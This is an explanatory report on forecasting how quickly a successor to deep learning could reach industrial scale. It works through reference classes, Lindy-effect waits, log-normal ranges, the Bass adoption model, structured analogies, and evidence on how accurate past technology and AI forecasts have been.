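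Much of the missing factor seems to come from one change that helps large models more than small ones. Suppose a transformer is 5 times as efficient as a recurrent network in a small model and 50 times as efficient in a large one. If a company switches to transformers and then builds larger models without changing its algorithms further, the algorithms will appear to have improved another tenfold.

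Setting the transformer itself aside, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added at most about tenfold since 2018. He allows 3 for dividing a model into "experts", 1.5 for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for tricks they left out:

3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9.

His breakdown of nanochat's low price is equally rough. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost of matching it fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might consist of

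6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning for the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Judging by these figures, a new paradigm would not need thousands of person-years of refinement to reach most of its potential efficiency. It could use the cheaper hardware that already exists and, if it learns from text, the cleaner datasets too. Byrnes considers the comparison weak evidence and notes that he has never trained an LLM and wrote the post quickly.

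*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the computation latecomers needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This estimate includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. Better data and lessons copied from stronger models can produce such large gains without any change to the core algorithm, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. A successor to deep learning could share in those gains only if it could learn from similar data.

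Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to LLM training helped more when developers used more computation. If the same is true of a new paradigm, small experiments will make it look less promising than it is. Researchers would then need large clusters to discover its advantages. They would have to persuade data centre owners to lend them those clusters before they could demonstrate the advantages, so existing data centres would speed up this stage only for researchers the owners trust.

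### Can AI now do some of the work?

People had to write the kernels and frameworks for earlier paradigms. Developers can now give part of that work to LLMs, as OpenAI did when its coding model wrote many of the routines for Jalapeño. This approach should work fairly well for a new learning algorithm, at least for individual routines, because its inventors would normally have a slow version that runs on an ordinary processor. An LLM could try thousands of faster versions while a program checked whether each gave the same answers as the slow one.

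The measured effects on whole projects are smaller than the best examples suggest. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs propose changes to code and a program scores them, had made an important kernel used in training Gemini 23 percent faster. This shortened training by 1 percent, because the kernel accounted for a small part of the training time. A new paradigm might gain much more, since experts would not already have spent years optimizing its kernels.

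METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, discusses several cases of AI contributing to hard optimisation problems. They include AlphaEvolve and the public contest that produced Muon, where some entrants now use LLMs to find improvements. METR cautions that it is difficult to compare these contributions with the human effort behind them, and that people mostly report the successes. It is also easy to credit the wrong cause for an improvement. According to Byrnes, the contest's entrants got a 9 percent gain in speed in 2024 just from installing a newer version of PyTorch.

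METR also distinguishes how much AI contributes to research work from how much it speeds up the resulting progress. An LLM might write most of a laboratory's code without making the laboratory's models improve much faster, if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs or deciding what to try. Byrnes expects LLMs to help people find and develop the next paradigm only in the way that PyTorch and online papers do. Alexander is more optimistic and expects the field to speed up once AI can contribute to research.

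The time saved would depend on how much of the schedule is programming. Suppose a method takes 36 months to scale up, and unfinished software holds up all other work for 12 of them. If LLMs made programming three times as fast, those 12 months would become 4, and scaling up would take 28 months.

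## Turning past cases into a forecast

A schedule that adds up stages, like the 28 months above, is an inside view, and it leaves out whatever the planner failed to think of. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman, who was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. He had known this but had not used it in his own forecast. The team finished eight years later.

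### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a procedure for getting an expert to use such knowledge. One of their examples is a publisher who wants to forecast the sales of a book:

- Choose the class. The publisher could compare the book with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type.
- Obtain the distribution. Suppose books in the chosen class sell 4,000 copies on average. The publisher also needs to know how widely sales vary.
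- Place the new case in it. The editor likes the manuscript and expects it to sell 12,000 copies.
- Adjust. Editors often misjudge books, so the estimate should move back toward the average.

The size of the adjustment depends on how reliable the editor's judgement is. Suppose the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time:

Reliability: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

Corrected forecast: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

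An editor who predicted sales no better than chance would have a reliability of zero and should forecast 4,000 copies for every book. Kahneman and Tversky presented the procedure as a suggestion and noted that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

Flyvbjerg helped turn the idea into official practice in Britain. He and the consulting firm Cowi collected the cost overruns of 172 finished road projects for the Department for Transport. About half had overrun by more than 15 percent and a fifth by more than 32 percent. A new road estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million if the government accepts an even chance of overspending, or £132 million if it accepts a one-in-five chance. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller addition only if the managers had evidence that they were significantly better at estimating costs than their predecessors. Byrnes should have similar evidence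 for his reduction from seven years to between three and six.

Applying the correction to Byrnes's estimate shows how much depends on the class. Take 4.5 years, the middle of his range, and assume a reliability of 0.6. If the class contains only deep learning and expert systems, the average is about 6.25 years. If it contains all seven methods that reached scale, the average is about three:

Two large changes: 6.25 + 0.6 × (4.5 − 6.25) = 5.2 years.

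All seven successes: 3 + 0.6 × (4.5 − 3) = 3.9 years.

The same guess looks too optimistic in the first class and too pessimistic in the second. The 0.6 is also invented, because there is no record of past guesses about new paradigms to calculate it from.

Good judgement also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than one might expect. According to Kahneman and Tversky, under standard statistical assumptions the range for a single case is √(1 − reliability²) times as wide as the range for its class. If reliability is 0.6, the range for the case is 0.8 times as wide, so the forecaster can narrow it by only a fifth.

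### Which class, and which dates?

Philosophers call the choice among possible classes, such as all books or only psychology textbooks, the reference class problem.

One proposed way to choose past cases is to use those that match the new case on every feature that affects the outcome. This works for valuing a house, because thousands of sales show that the number of bathrooms affects the price and the owner's eye colour does not. The record of AI methods is much too short for this, since seven successes are too few to separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of its date.

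*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that planners tend to remember successful projects most easily, and recommends collecting unsuccessful ones as well. The same bias could affect a forecast based on deep learning, which is about the easiest case in AI to remember.

Even after choosing deep learning, a forecaster still has to decide when it started and finished:

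| Start | End in 2015 (TensorFlow, first TPUs in use) | End in 2019 (GPT-2) | End in 2022 (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 (backpropagation becomes popular) | 29 years | 33 years | 36 years |
| 2009 (ImageNet, speech recognition on GPUs) | 6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |

The longest duration is twelve times the shortest. Counting from the first decisive result rules out 1986 as a starting point, but 2009 is harder to rule out, since Hinton's group got its surprising speech result that year. Someone who counted seven years from 2009 would have expected industrial scale in 2016, three years before GPT-2. Anyone who applies the seven-year figure to a new paradigm faces the same difficulty, because they must recognise its equivalent of AlexNet when it appears.

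The dates also have to follow the same rule in every case. A forecaster who measures deep learning up to ChatGPT, which gives ten years, must also measure the transformer up to ChatGPT, which gives five years instead of three. Otherwise, some of the difference between the two methods comes from using different endpoints.

Kahneman and Tversky used a similar question, how long a novel product takes to reach the market, as an example of a forecast with no obvious reference class, because past cases differ so much. Projects in different technologies are easier to compare, though, by how far they exceeded their budgets than by what they cost. For AI methods, the equivalent measure would be how many times longer each took to scale up than its supporters expected. But this requires their early forecasts, and there is no 2012 forecast to compare with Byrnes's seven-year figure.

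### What a single case can show

Suppose the past durations and the next one are exchangeable, which means that every order from shortest to longest is equally likely. The next duration then has the same chance of landing in any position. With *n* past cases there are *n* + 1 positions, so

probability that the next is shorter than all the others = 1 ÷ (*n* + 1).

With deep learning as the only past case, the chance that its successor will reach industrial scale faster is one half. The chance would be the same if deep learning had taken 70 years instead of seven. One case is also not enough to estimate how much faster the successor would be.

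A forecaster who thinks a new paradigm will probably take less than seven years therefore needs another reason, such as the tools and money it could take over from deep learning. Giving a scale-up of under seven years less than a 10 percent chance requires even more support. The formula 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) falls below 10 percent only when *n* is at least 10, so the forecaster would need evidence as strong as ten earlier paradigms that all took seven years or more. Nobody has such a list, so the forecast would have to rest on something known about the new method itself, for instance that it runs very badly on existing chips.

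The same reasoning works with more cases. The chance that the next duration is shorter than the *k*th shortest of *n* past ones is *k* ÷ (*n* + 1). Methods that have not reached scale can be included if they have already passed the seven-year mark, because their position in the order is then clear:

| Past cases | Chance that the next takes less than seven years |
|---|---|
| Deep learning | 1 ÷ 2 = 50 percent |
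| Deep learning and expert systems | 2 ÷ 3 = 67 percent |
| Those two and neuromorphic chips | 2 ÷ 4 = 50 percent |
| All seven successes | 7 ÷ 8 = 88 percent |
| All seven, neuromorphic chips and capsule networks | 7 ÷ 10 = 70 percent |

The 88 percent is the least relevant figure for a method that replaces gradient-based training, because five of the seven successes kept it.

The ranking calculation assumes exchangeability, which is also doubtful. The next paradigm will start with data centres and budgets that deep learning lacked, which makes a shorter duration more likely. But if people picked deep learning as the example partly because it scaled up so fast, a typical successor would be slower, and its chance of taking less than seven years would be below half.

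### A range from three durations

Ranking past cases by duration can give a range of years only when there are many cases. With few cases, the forecaster has to assume a shape for the distribution. One suitable choice is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. It excludes negative durations and makes taking at least twice the median time as likely as taking at most half of it.

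As an illustration, take durations of seven, five and two years, roughly those of deep learning, expert systems and diffusion models:

Natural logarithms: 1.95, 1.61 and 0.69.

Average: 1.42. Standard deviation: 0.65.

Median forecast: e^1.42 ≈ 4.1 years.

If these three cases revealed the true average and spread, 80 percent of future durations would fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, or between 1.8 and 9.5 years. But both figures are themselves uncertain. Statisticians allow for an uncertain average by multiplying the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/3), or 1.15. For the uncertain spread, they replace 1.28 with 1.89, a value from Student's *t* distribution, which has thicker tails than the bell curve:

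Margin: 1.89 × 1.15 × 0.65 = 1.41.

Lower limit: e^(1.42 − 1.41) ≈ 1 year.

Upper limit: e^(1.42 + 1.41) ≈ 17 years.

The 80 percent interval therefore runs from about one to 17 years. The median of four years is within Byrnes's range of three to six, but that range holds only about 31 percent of the probability. The forecast probability that scale-up takes less than seven years is about 72 percent.

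The limits are sensitive to the shortest duration. If it were one year instead of two, the median would fall to 3.3 years, but the upper limit would rise from 17 years to about 31. This is because the cases would be further apart, so the formula would widen the range in both directions. Kahneman and Tversky warned that estimates of extreme values cannot be reliable when data are sparse.

The calculation also treats the three cases as independent, and they are not. Diffusion models, for instance, built on deep learning. Cases that share causes tend to resemble one another, so the spread among them is smaller than the spread among unrelated methods. Suppose that the logarithms of the three durations have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but none with that of the new paradigm. The observed variance is 0.65², or 0.42, and the forecaster has to correct it:

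True variance: 0.42 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

Variance of the average: 0.84 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.56.

Combined standard deviation: √(0.84 + 0.56) = 1.18.

80 percent interval: e^(1.42 ± 1.89 × 1.18), or about 0.4 to 38 years.

The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and two of these cases have more in common with each other than either has with expert systems. The interval widens only because the new paradigm is assumed not to share the causes that the old ones have in common. If it shared them to the same degree, the original interval of one to 17 years would still apply. A method that can use PyTorch and today's GPUs comes closer to sharing those causes than one that cannot.

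All three cases succeeded, so both intervals also take it for granted that the new method will reach scale at some point.

### How long until the discovery?

None of these calculations includes the wait for a new paradigm to appear. Alexander estimates that wait using the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to last longer the longer they have already lasted. He applies it to the current period without a breakthrough, which has lasted nine years if the transformer was the last breakthrough of its size.

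The formula follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next. Let *t* be the years since the last one and *x* the years still to wait. The share of the gap that has passed is *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*), and it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that this share is below one third, for example, is one third. It is below one third exactly when *x* is more than twice *t*. In general,

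probability that the wait exceeds *x* years = *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*).

For *t* = 9:

More than 3 years: 9 ÷ 12 = 75 percent.

More than 9 years: 9 ÷ 18 = 50 percent.

More than 27 years: 9 ÷ 36 = 25 percent.

The middle half of the probability therefore lies between three and 27 years. For a change as large as deep learning, with *t* = 16, it lies between about five and 48 years.

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) traces the reasoning to Richard Gott, who used it on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969. The wall was eight years old, and Gott predicted that it would stand for another third of its age to three times its age, or 2.66 to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

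Gott also derived the formula another way. If someone knows nothing about how long a thing will last, a lifespan of 1 to 10 years is at first as likely as one of 10 to 100 years, and so on for each order of magnitude. Learning the thing's present age rules out shorter lifespans. It also makes very long ones less likely, because someone could have come across a long-lived thing at many other ages.

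Ord points out that this depends on knowing nothing else, and people know a good deal about AI research. Alexander notes that the easiest ideas may already have been found, which would lengthen the wait, but that the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, which would shorten it. He expects the growth in researchers to matter more and calls his estimate "a useful upper bound". That is a loose use of the term, since the formula gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years and an infinite average wait.

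His remark that growing fields tend to produce advances at a roughly constant pace suggests a different formula. If breakthroughs arrived at random at a known, steady rate, the time already spent waiting would not affect how much longer the wait would last. With an average of one breakthrough every nine years, the median wait would be 6.2 years, with a 50% chance of a wait between 2.6 and 12.5 years. The two formulas give similar estimates for an early discovery but very different estimates for a late one.

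The Lindy effect reappears if the rate is steady but unknown, as Ord shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that breakthroughs come every three years on average or every 30. The chance of nine years without one is

Every 3 years: e^(−9 ÷ 3) ≈ 5 percent.

Every 30 years: e^(−9 ÷ 30) ≈ 74 percent.

After nine quiet years, the slow rate has a probability of 74 ÷ (74 + 5), or about 94 percent. The expected wait has become longer, although the research has not changed.

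The estimate also depends on which advance it counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks continues after the transformer with chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Someone who thought reasoning models were as large an advance as the transformer would put the median wait for the next one at two years.

Lindy estimates can also be right on average even if each one is far off. Ord gives the example of predicting, in every year of every person's life, that the person will live as long again. Half the predictions would be too high and half too low, but the prediction would be absurd for a child of three or a woman of 80. In another piece, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for a very broad distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, instead of a short or a long timeline. The gap between three years and 27 illustrates how broad such a distribution can be.

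### The Bass model of adoption

Once a product is on sale, forecasters can use a model that Frank Bass introduced in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). It rests on the idea that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Let *F* be the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far. Then

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

The left side is the rate at which the share grows. On the right, 1 − *F* is the share who have yet to buy, *p* measures how readily people buy without any example to follow, and *q* measures how strongly earlier buyers influence them. Averages across past products are about 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*, with time in years:

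At launch: (0.03 + 0) × 1 = 3 percent of eventual buyers a year.

When half have bought: (0.03 + 0.19) × 0.5 = 11 percent a year.

When 90 percent have bought: (0.03 + 0.342) × 0.1 = 3.7 percent a year.

Growth is slow at first because there are few buyers to imitate, and slow at the end because few people remain. Solving the equation gives

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)) ÷ (1 + (*q* ÷ *p*) × e^(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)).

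Half of the eventual buyers have bought after about 6.5 years, and 90 percent after about 12. Across the typical ranges of *p* and *q*, the halfway point falls between 5.5 and 11 years after launch.

The 6.5 years are close to Byrnes's seven only by coincidence. Bass's model starts when people can buy a product, and by then much of the scale-up may be over. The model also doesn't predict how many people will eventually buy the product. The same curve can describe a product that ends with a thousand users or a billion.

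Bass tested the model on historical data for 11 kinds of consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. *Diffusion of New Products* describes the same pattern in many other products and services across many countries. But most of these products had already found buyers, so their averages may overstate the prospects of a new product that could still fail.

The model is most useful for forecasting how a new paradigm's frameworks or commercial services would spread. At the average values, a product takes nearly ten years to reach 80 percent of its eventual users. Within seven years of its first test version, PyTorch was used in about 80 percent of the NeurIPS papers that named a framework. It therefore spread faster than the average product, even if its share would eventually have reached 100 percent. PyTorch was free, and its users already knew how to train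 neural networks.

Later versions of the model cover products that replace one another, such as successive generations of computer chips. Researchers have generally found similar values of *p* and *q* from one generation to the next. This is a reason not to assume that customers will adopt a new kind of AI faster than the last one, even if developers can build it faster.

### Structured analogies

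People who argue from history often choose the case that supports what they already believe. In 2007, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong described a method called structured analogies, which is meant to make that harder. An organiser gives several experts a description of the situation. Working separately, the experts list every similar past case they can think of, rate how similar each one is and record how it turned out. The organiser then uses a rule chosen in advance to turn their answers into a forecast, such as taking the outcome of each expert's closest analogy.

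Consider two invented experts who rate past methods out of ten for their similarity to a new paradigm:

| | Deep learning (7 years) | Expert systems (5.5 years) | Transformer (3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Expert B | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Closest analogies: seven years for A and three for B.

Averages weighted by similarity, A: (8 × 7 + 6 × 5.5 + 3 × 3) ÷ 17 = 5.8 years.

The same for B: (5 × 7 + 2 × 5.5 + 8 × 3) ÷ 15 = 4.7 years.

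The experts' closest analogies are four years apart, but their weighted averages differ by only about one year. The ratings also show that A thinks the new paradigm would need new software and skills, while B thinks it could use what exists. They can then focus on that disagreement, perhaps by testing how well the method runs on a GPU.

Unlike an average of durations, the method can account for paradigms that failed to scale. An expert who thinks the new paradigm most resembles capsule networks can answer that it will never reach industrial scale. The method's weakness is that AI experts already know how long deep learning took, so someone who expects a quick scale-up may unintentionally rate the quick cases as more similar.

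### Putting the periods together

The methods apply to different parts of the schedule, and each requires different information:

| Method | What it can forecast | What the forecaster has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Whether the next scale-up will be shorter than a past one | Comparable cases, including unfinished ones |
| Log-normal distribution | A range for scale-up time, if the method succeeds | Several finished cases that share few causes |
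| Structured analogies | Scale-up time, or success and failure | Experts who know the past cases well |
| Lindy formula | The wait for a discovery | The date of the last comparable discovery |
| Bass model | The spread of a product already on sale | The eventual number of users, with early sales or a similar product |

Someone who wants to know when a new paradigm will reach industrial scale, starting from today, has to add the wait for a discovery to the scale-up time. With Alexander's 16 years for a change as large as deep learning, the chance that the discovery comes within *x* years is *x* ÷ (16 + *x*). The chance of reaching industrial scale within ten years is then

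Scale-up of 7 years: the discovery must come within 3 years, so 3 ÷ 19 = 16 percent.

Scale-up of 4 years: within 6 years, so 6 ÷ 22 = 27 percent.

Scale-up of 1 year: within 9 years, so 9 ÷ 25 = 36 percent.

Shortening the scale-up from seven years to four raises the chance that a new paradigm reaches industrial scale within ten years by more than half. It raises the chance within 30 years only from 59 to 62 percent, because nearly all the uncertainty over that period is about when someone makes the discovery.

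## How accurate such forecasts have been

Researchers have compared forecasts from most of these methods with what later happened, but mainly for construction budgets, wars, consumer products and military equipment. Some of their findings apply better than others to a new AI paradigm.

### Reference classes

Transport planners have a poor forecasting record. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost an average of 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. Rail lines also attracted about half the forecast number of passengers. Cost forecasts did not improve over the 70 years covered by his data. If poor data were the main cause, he argues, the errors would go in both directions and would shrink as the data improved. He blames optimism and deliberate distortion, since a city that admits the likely cost of a railway may lose the funding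 to one that understates it. People raising money for an unproven AI method have a similar incentive.

Those figures show how inaccurate ordinary forecasts are, but not whether reference classes do better. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference classes with the usual methods on records of real projects. Those methods included Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a project plan many times with randomly varied costs and durations, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work finished so far. Reference classes gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. The time result is more relevant here because this report is about how long scale-up takes.

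In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) objects that such studies work in hindsight, on projects that have already won approval and finished. She looked at genuine forecasts instead. Britain made reference classes compulsory for large public projects in 2003, and 39 big transport projects approved after that and completed before 2019 overran their budgets by 5 percent on average. An earlier review of 50 large public projects had found an average of 38 percent. Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation without a reference class:

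British projects: 62 percent stayed within budget, compared with a target of 50 percent.

American projects: 53 percent stayed within budget, compared with a target of 70 percent.

Some of the British improvement is automatic, because adding an allowance to a budget reduces the average overrun even if planners understand their projects no better than before. Individual results still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, compared with the American figure of 27. Reference classes seem to have removed most of the average bias while leaving a lot of uncertainty about each project. A correct average is therefore much more useful to a government building dozens of roads than to someone forecasting a single paradigm.

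The first practical use of the British figures was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million. Consultants used the reference class for rail to estimate that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of covering the cost, and £400 million an 80 percent chance. The city's tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost equal to £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison is rough because the route that opened combined parts of two planned lines. The consultants were right to raise the promoters' figure, but they raised it by much too little.

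*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) describes another failure, in a Danish programme to replace railway signals. The method allows for some projects exceeding its estimates, so two failures do not refute it, but they show how little protection it gives in a single case.

### Why roads are easier

The British reference class for roads contained 172 finished projects, so about 34 of them lay above the 80th percentile. Of the seven AI methods that reached industrial scale, only one or two would. The average is also much less certain in a small class. With a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, roughly the figure for road costs, the typical error in the average would be

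172 projects: 30 ÷ √172 ≈ 2 points.

Seven projects: 30 ÷ √7 ≈ 11 points.

Two projects: 30 ÷ √2 ≈ 21 points.

The last line is the relevant one for a forecaster who accepts only deep learning and expert systems as comparable.

More cases would help only if they resembled the new one. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues used statistical tests to check that projects within each transport category carried similar risks. Nobody can run such a test on seven AI methods that differ in almost every way. Flyvbjerg also warns that choosing a reference class is harder when managers are introducing "new and unfamiliar technologies", and that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

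The British guidance also has a category for developing IT systems, which is closer to AI than road building is. For roads, it gives a specific percentage to add to the budget at each level of risk, but for IT systems it gives only a range of 10 to 200 percent, with no probabilities. Even for ordinary software, then, the method loses most of the precision that makes it attractive.

### Analogies and expertise

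The evidence on analogies comes from forecasts of what people would decide in conflicts. In *The Ombudsman*, Green compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice forecasts for eight real conflicts. The experts, using only their own judgement, did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, then tested whether experts do better with structured analogies. These were the shares of correct forecasts, again for eight conflicts:

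| How the experts forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 32 percent |
| Structured analogies | 46 percent |
| Structured analogies, by experts who knew at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest | 60 percent |

Letting the experts work together did not help.

Analogies improved the forecasts substantially, but more than half were still wrong, and the test covered only eight conflicts. The experts also had to predict decisions, such as whether one side would give way, rather than a number of years, so the test doesn't show how large the errors would be in a forecast of scale-up time.

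The best-performing group would also be hard to recruit for AI. Anyone who helped scale up expert systems must have been working by the 1980s, whereas thousands of people have worked on transformers or diffusion models. An organiser looking for direct experience would therefore mostly find people who had worked on these newer methods, which scaled up in two or three years and kept gradient-based training. They might underestimate how long a method that replaced gradient-based training would take to scale up.

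### Fitting a curve too early

Forecasters who use the Bass model, the standard equation for the spread of a new product, can set its parameters to averages from past products or fit them to the new product's own early sales. Early sales are specific to the product, but they contain very little information about how many people will eventually buy it.

Let *m* be the eventual number of buyers and *N* the number so far. As before, *p* stands for unprompted buying and *q* for imitation. In numbers of people, the equation becomes

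new buyers per year = *pm* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q* ÷ *m*)*N*².

Take a product that will eventually have 1 million buyers, with the average values *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. When 50,000 people have bought it, the yearly rate is

30,000 + 17,500 − 950 = 46,550.

Only the last term, 950, separates a large market from a small one. The first does not, because 30,000 buyers could come from a small market with many enthusiasts or a large one with few. Now suppose that a poor holiday season reduces the rate to 44,000, about 5 percent less than expected. If the first two terms stay the same, the last one must be 3,500:

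30,000 + 17,500 − 3,500 = 44,000.

That would imply an eventual market of only about 271,000 people. A small random dip has made the forecaster underestimate the market by almost three-quarters. Once half a million people have bought, the last term is 95,000 and random dips matter far less:

30,000 + 175,000 − 95,000 = 110,000.

By then, however, the product is halfway through its spread.

Forecasters normally fit the curve to several years of data, which makes the errors smaller than in this example. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured these errors using simulated sales whose true values they knew. In conditions typical of marketing, the usual fitting method could underestimate *m* and *p* by 20 percent and overestimate *q* by 30 percent. It would then predict 800,000 buyers for a product that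 would eventually have a million.

They found the same pattern in real data on 12 innovations. The estimated market was often close to the number of people who had already adopted the innovation, as if growth were about to stop. When the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated market grew by about 5 percent and the estimate of *q* fell by about 10 percent. They made the model more flexible for six of the innovations, but the estimates then drifted even more.

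A Bass curve fitted to the first two or three years of adoption of a new paradigm's framework would therefore probably level off too soon. Using averages from past products avoids this bias, but the forecast then contains nothing specific to the new paradigm.

### What counts as a correct forecast

Reviews disagree widely about how accurate technology forecasts are, partly because they define a correct forecast differently. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made ten years ahead could be wrong by up to three years. By this strict standard, about 38 to 39 percent of forecasts for the next ten years were correct, but only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more.

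The rule gives a rough check on Byrnes's estimate that a new paradigm would take three to six years to scale up. The middle of his range is 4.5 years:

4.5 × 0.7 = 3.15 years.

4.5 × 1.3 = 5.85 years.

His range is almost exactly what Fye and colleagues would have counted as correct for a forecast of 4.5 years. Such a forecast, made on the day of the decisive result, would have a bit less than a 40 percent chance of being right if it were as good as the average short-range technology forecast. That is close to the 31 percent from the log-normal calculation, which used only three past durations. A forecast made today would also have to include the wait for a discovery, so it would often cover more than ten years, and forecasts that long were right much less often.

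Fye and colleagues tested nine features of the forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen. Expert forecasts were the most likely to name events that eventually happened. This suggests asking AI researchers whether a new method could scale, but using measured trends to estimate when.

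New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 review by Carie Mullins for the US Department of Defense that reached similar conclusions about method and horizon. Mullins also co-wrote the paper with Fye, so the two are not independent. Mullins warned against forecasts without dates, measures and testable events. A forecast of when a paradigm will reach industrial scale would therefore be hard to score unless the forecaster first set thresholds for that scale.

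Unlike transport planners, the technology forecasters were as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early. Correcting a technology forecast for optimism, as British officials do with road budgets, could therefore make it less accurate. But an event that has not happened yet has no date to compare with the forecast, and leaving such events out would make forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

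Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy over a longer period. They collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. One forecast was that armies would use unmanned ground vehicles as scouts. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average score was 0.76.

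For a forecast to count as true, the technology only had to exist by 2020 in at least one developed country. It was enough for someone to have built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a certain weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, because their rule required the weapon to appear within about seven years of 2020.

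They also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge and ignored qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". The result changes again, to 81 percent if one counts every forecast that was at least half true, and to 89 percent if one counts every forecast that pointed to a promising area of research. Under the last standard, a forecast of neuromorphic chips would count, although the chips have been in development for years without reaching industrial scale.

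An older set of forecasts did worse. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely.

| Review | Horizon | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Right date, within 30 percent of the horizon | 38–39 percent |
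| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The same | 14 percent |
| Albright | 33 years | Good and timely, in a panel's judgement | Under 50 percent |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76 percent on average |

All three reviews found that forecasts about computing, or information technology more broadly, were more accurate than other forecasts. About 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were correct. In the military set, forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, and only had to extend the trend.

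This is encouraging for forecasts about chips and training compute, which have long records, but a new learning paradigm has no such record when it first works. Its early results might improve quickly for a year and then stall, as capsule networks did after their success with handwritten digits.

None of these scores penalises forecasters for leaving something out, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge is a serious limitation. Someone who listed 20 likely developments in 2005 but did not think of deep learning could still have scored well. This limitation matters less once a paradigm exists and everyone is forecasting the same event, but it means the scores overstate how well forecasts give advance warning of the discovery itself.

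### Forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects and others "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities that they gave to what actually happened:

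| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

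The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. All four misses followed from language models improving faster than expected, so someone who underestimated that improvement would probably have missed all four.

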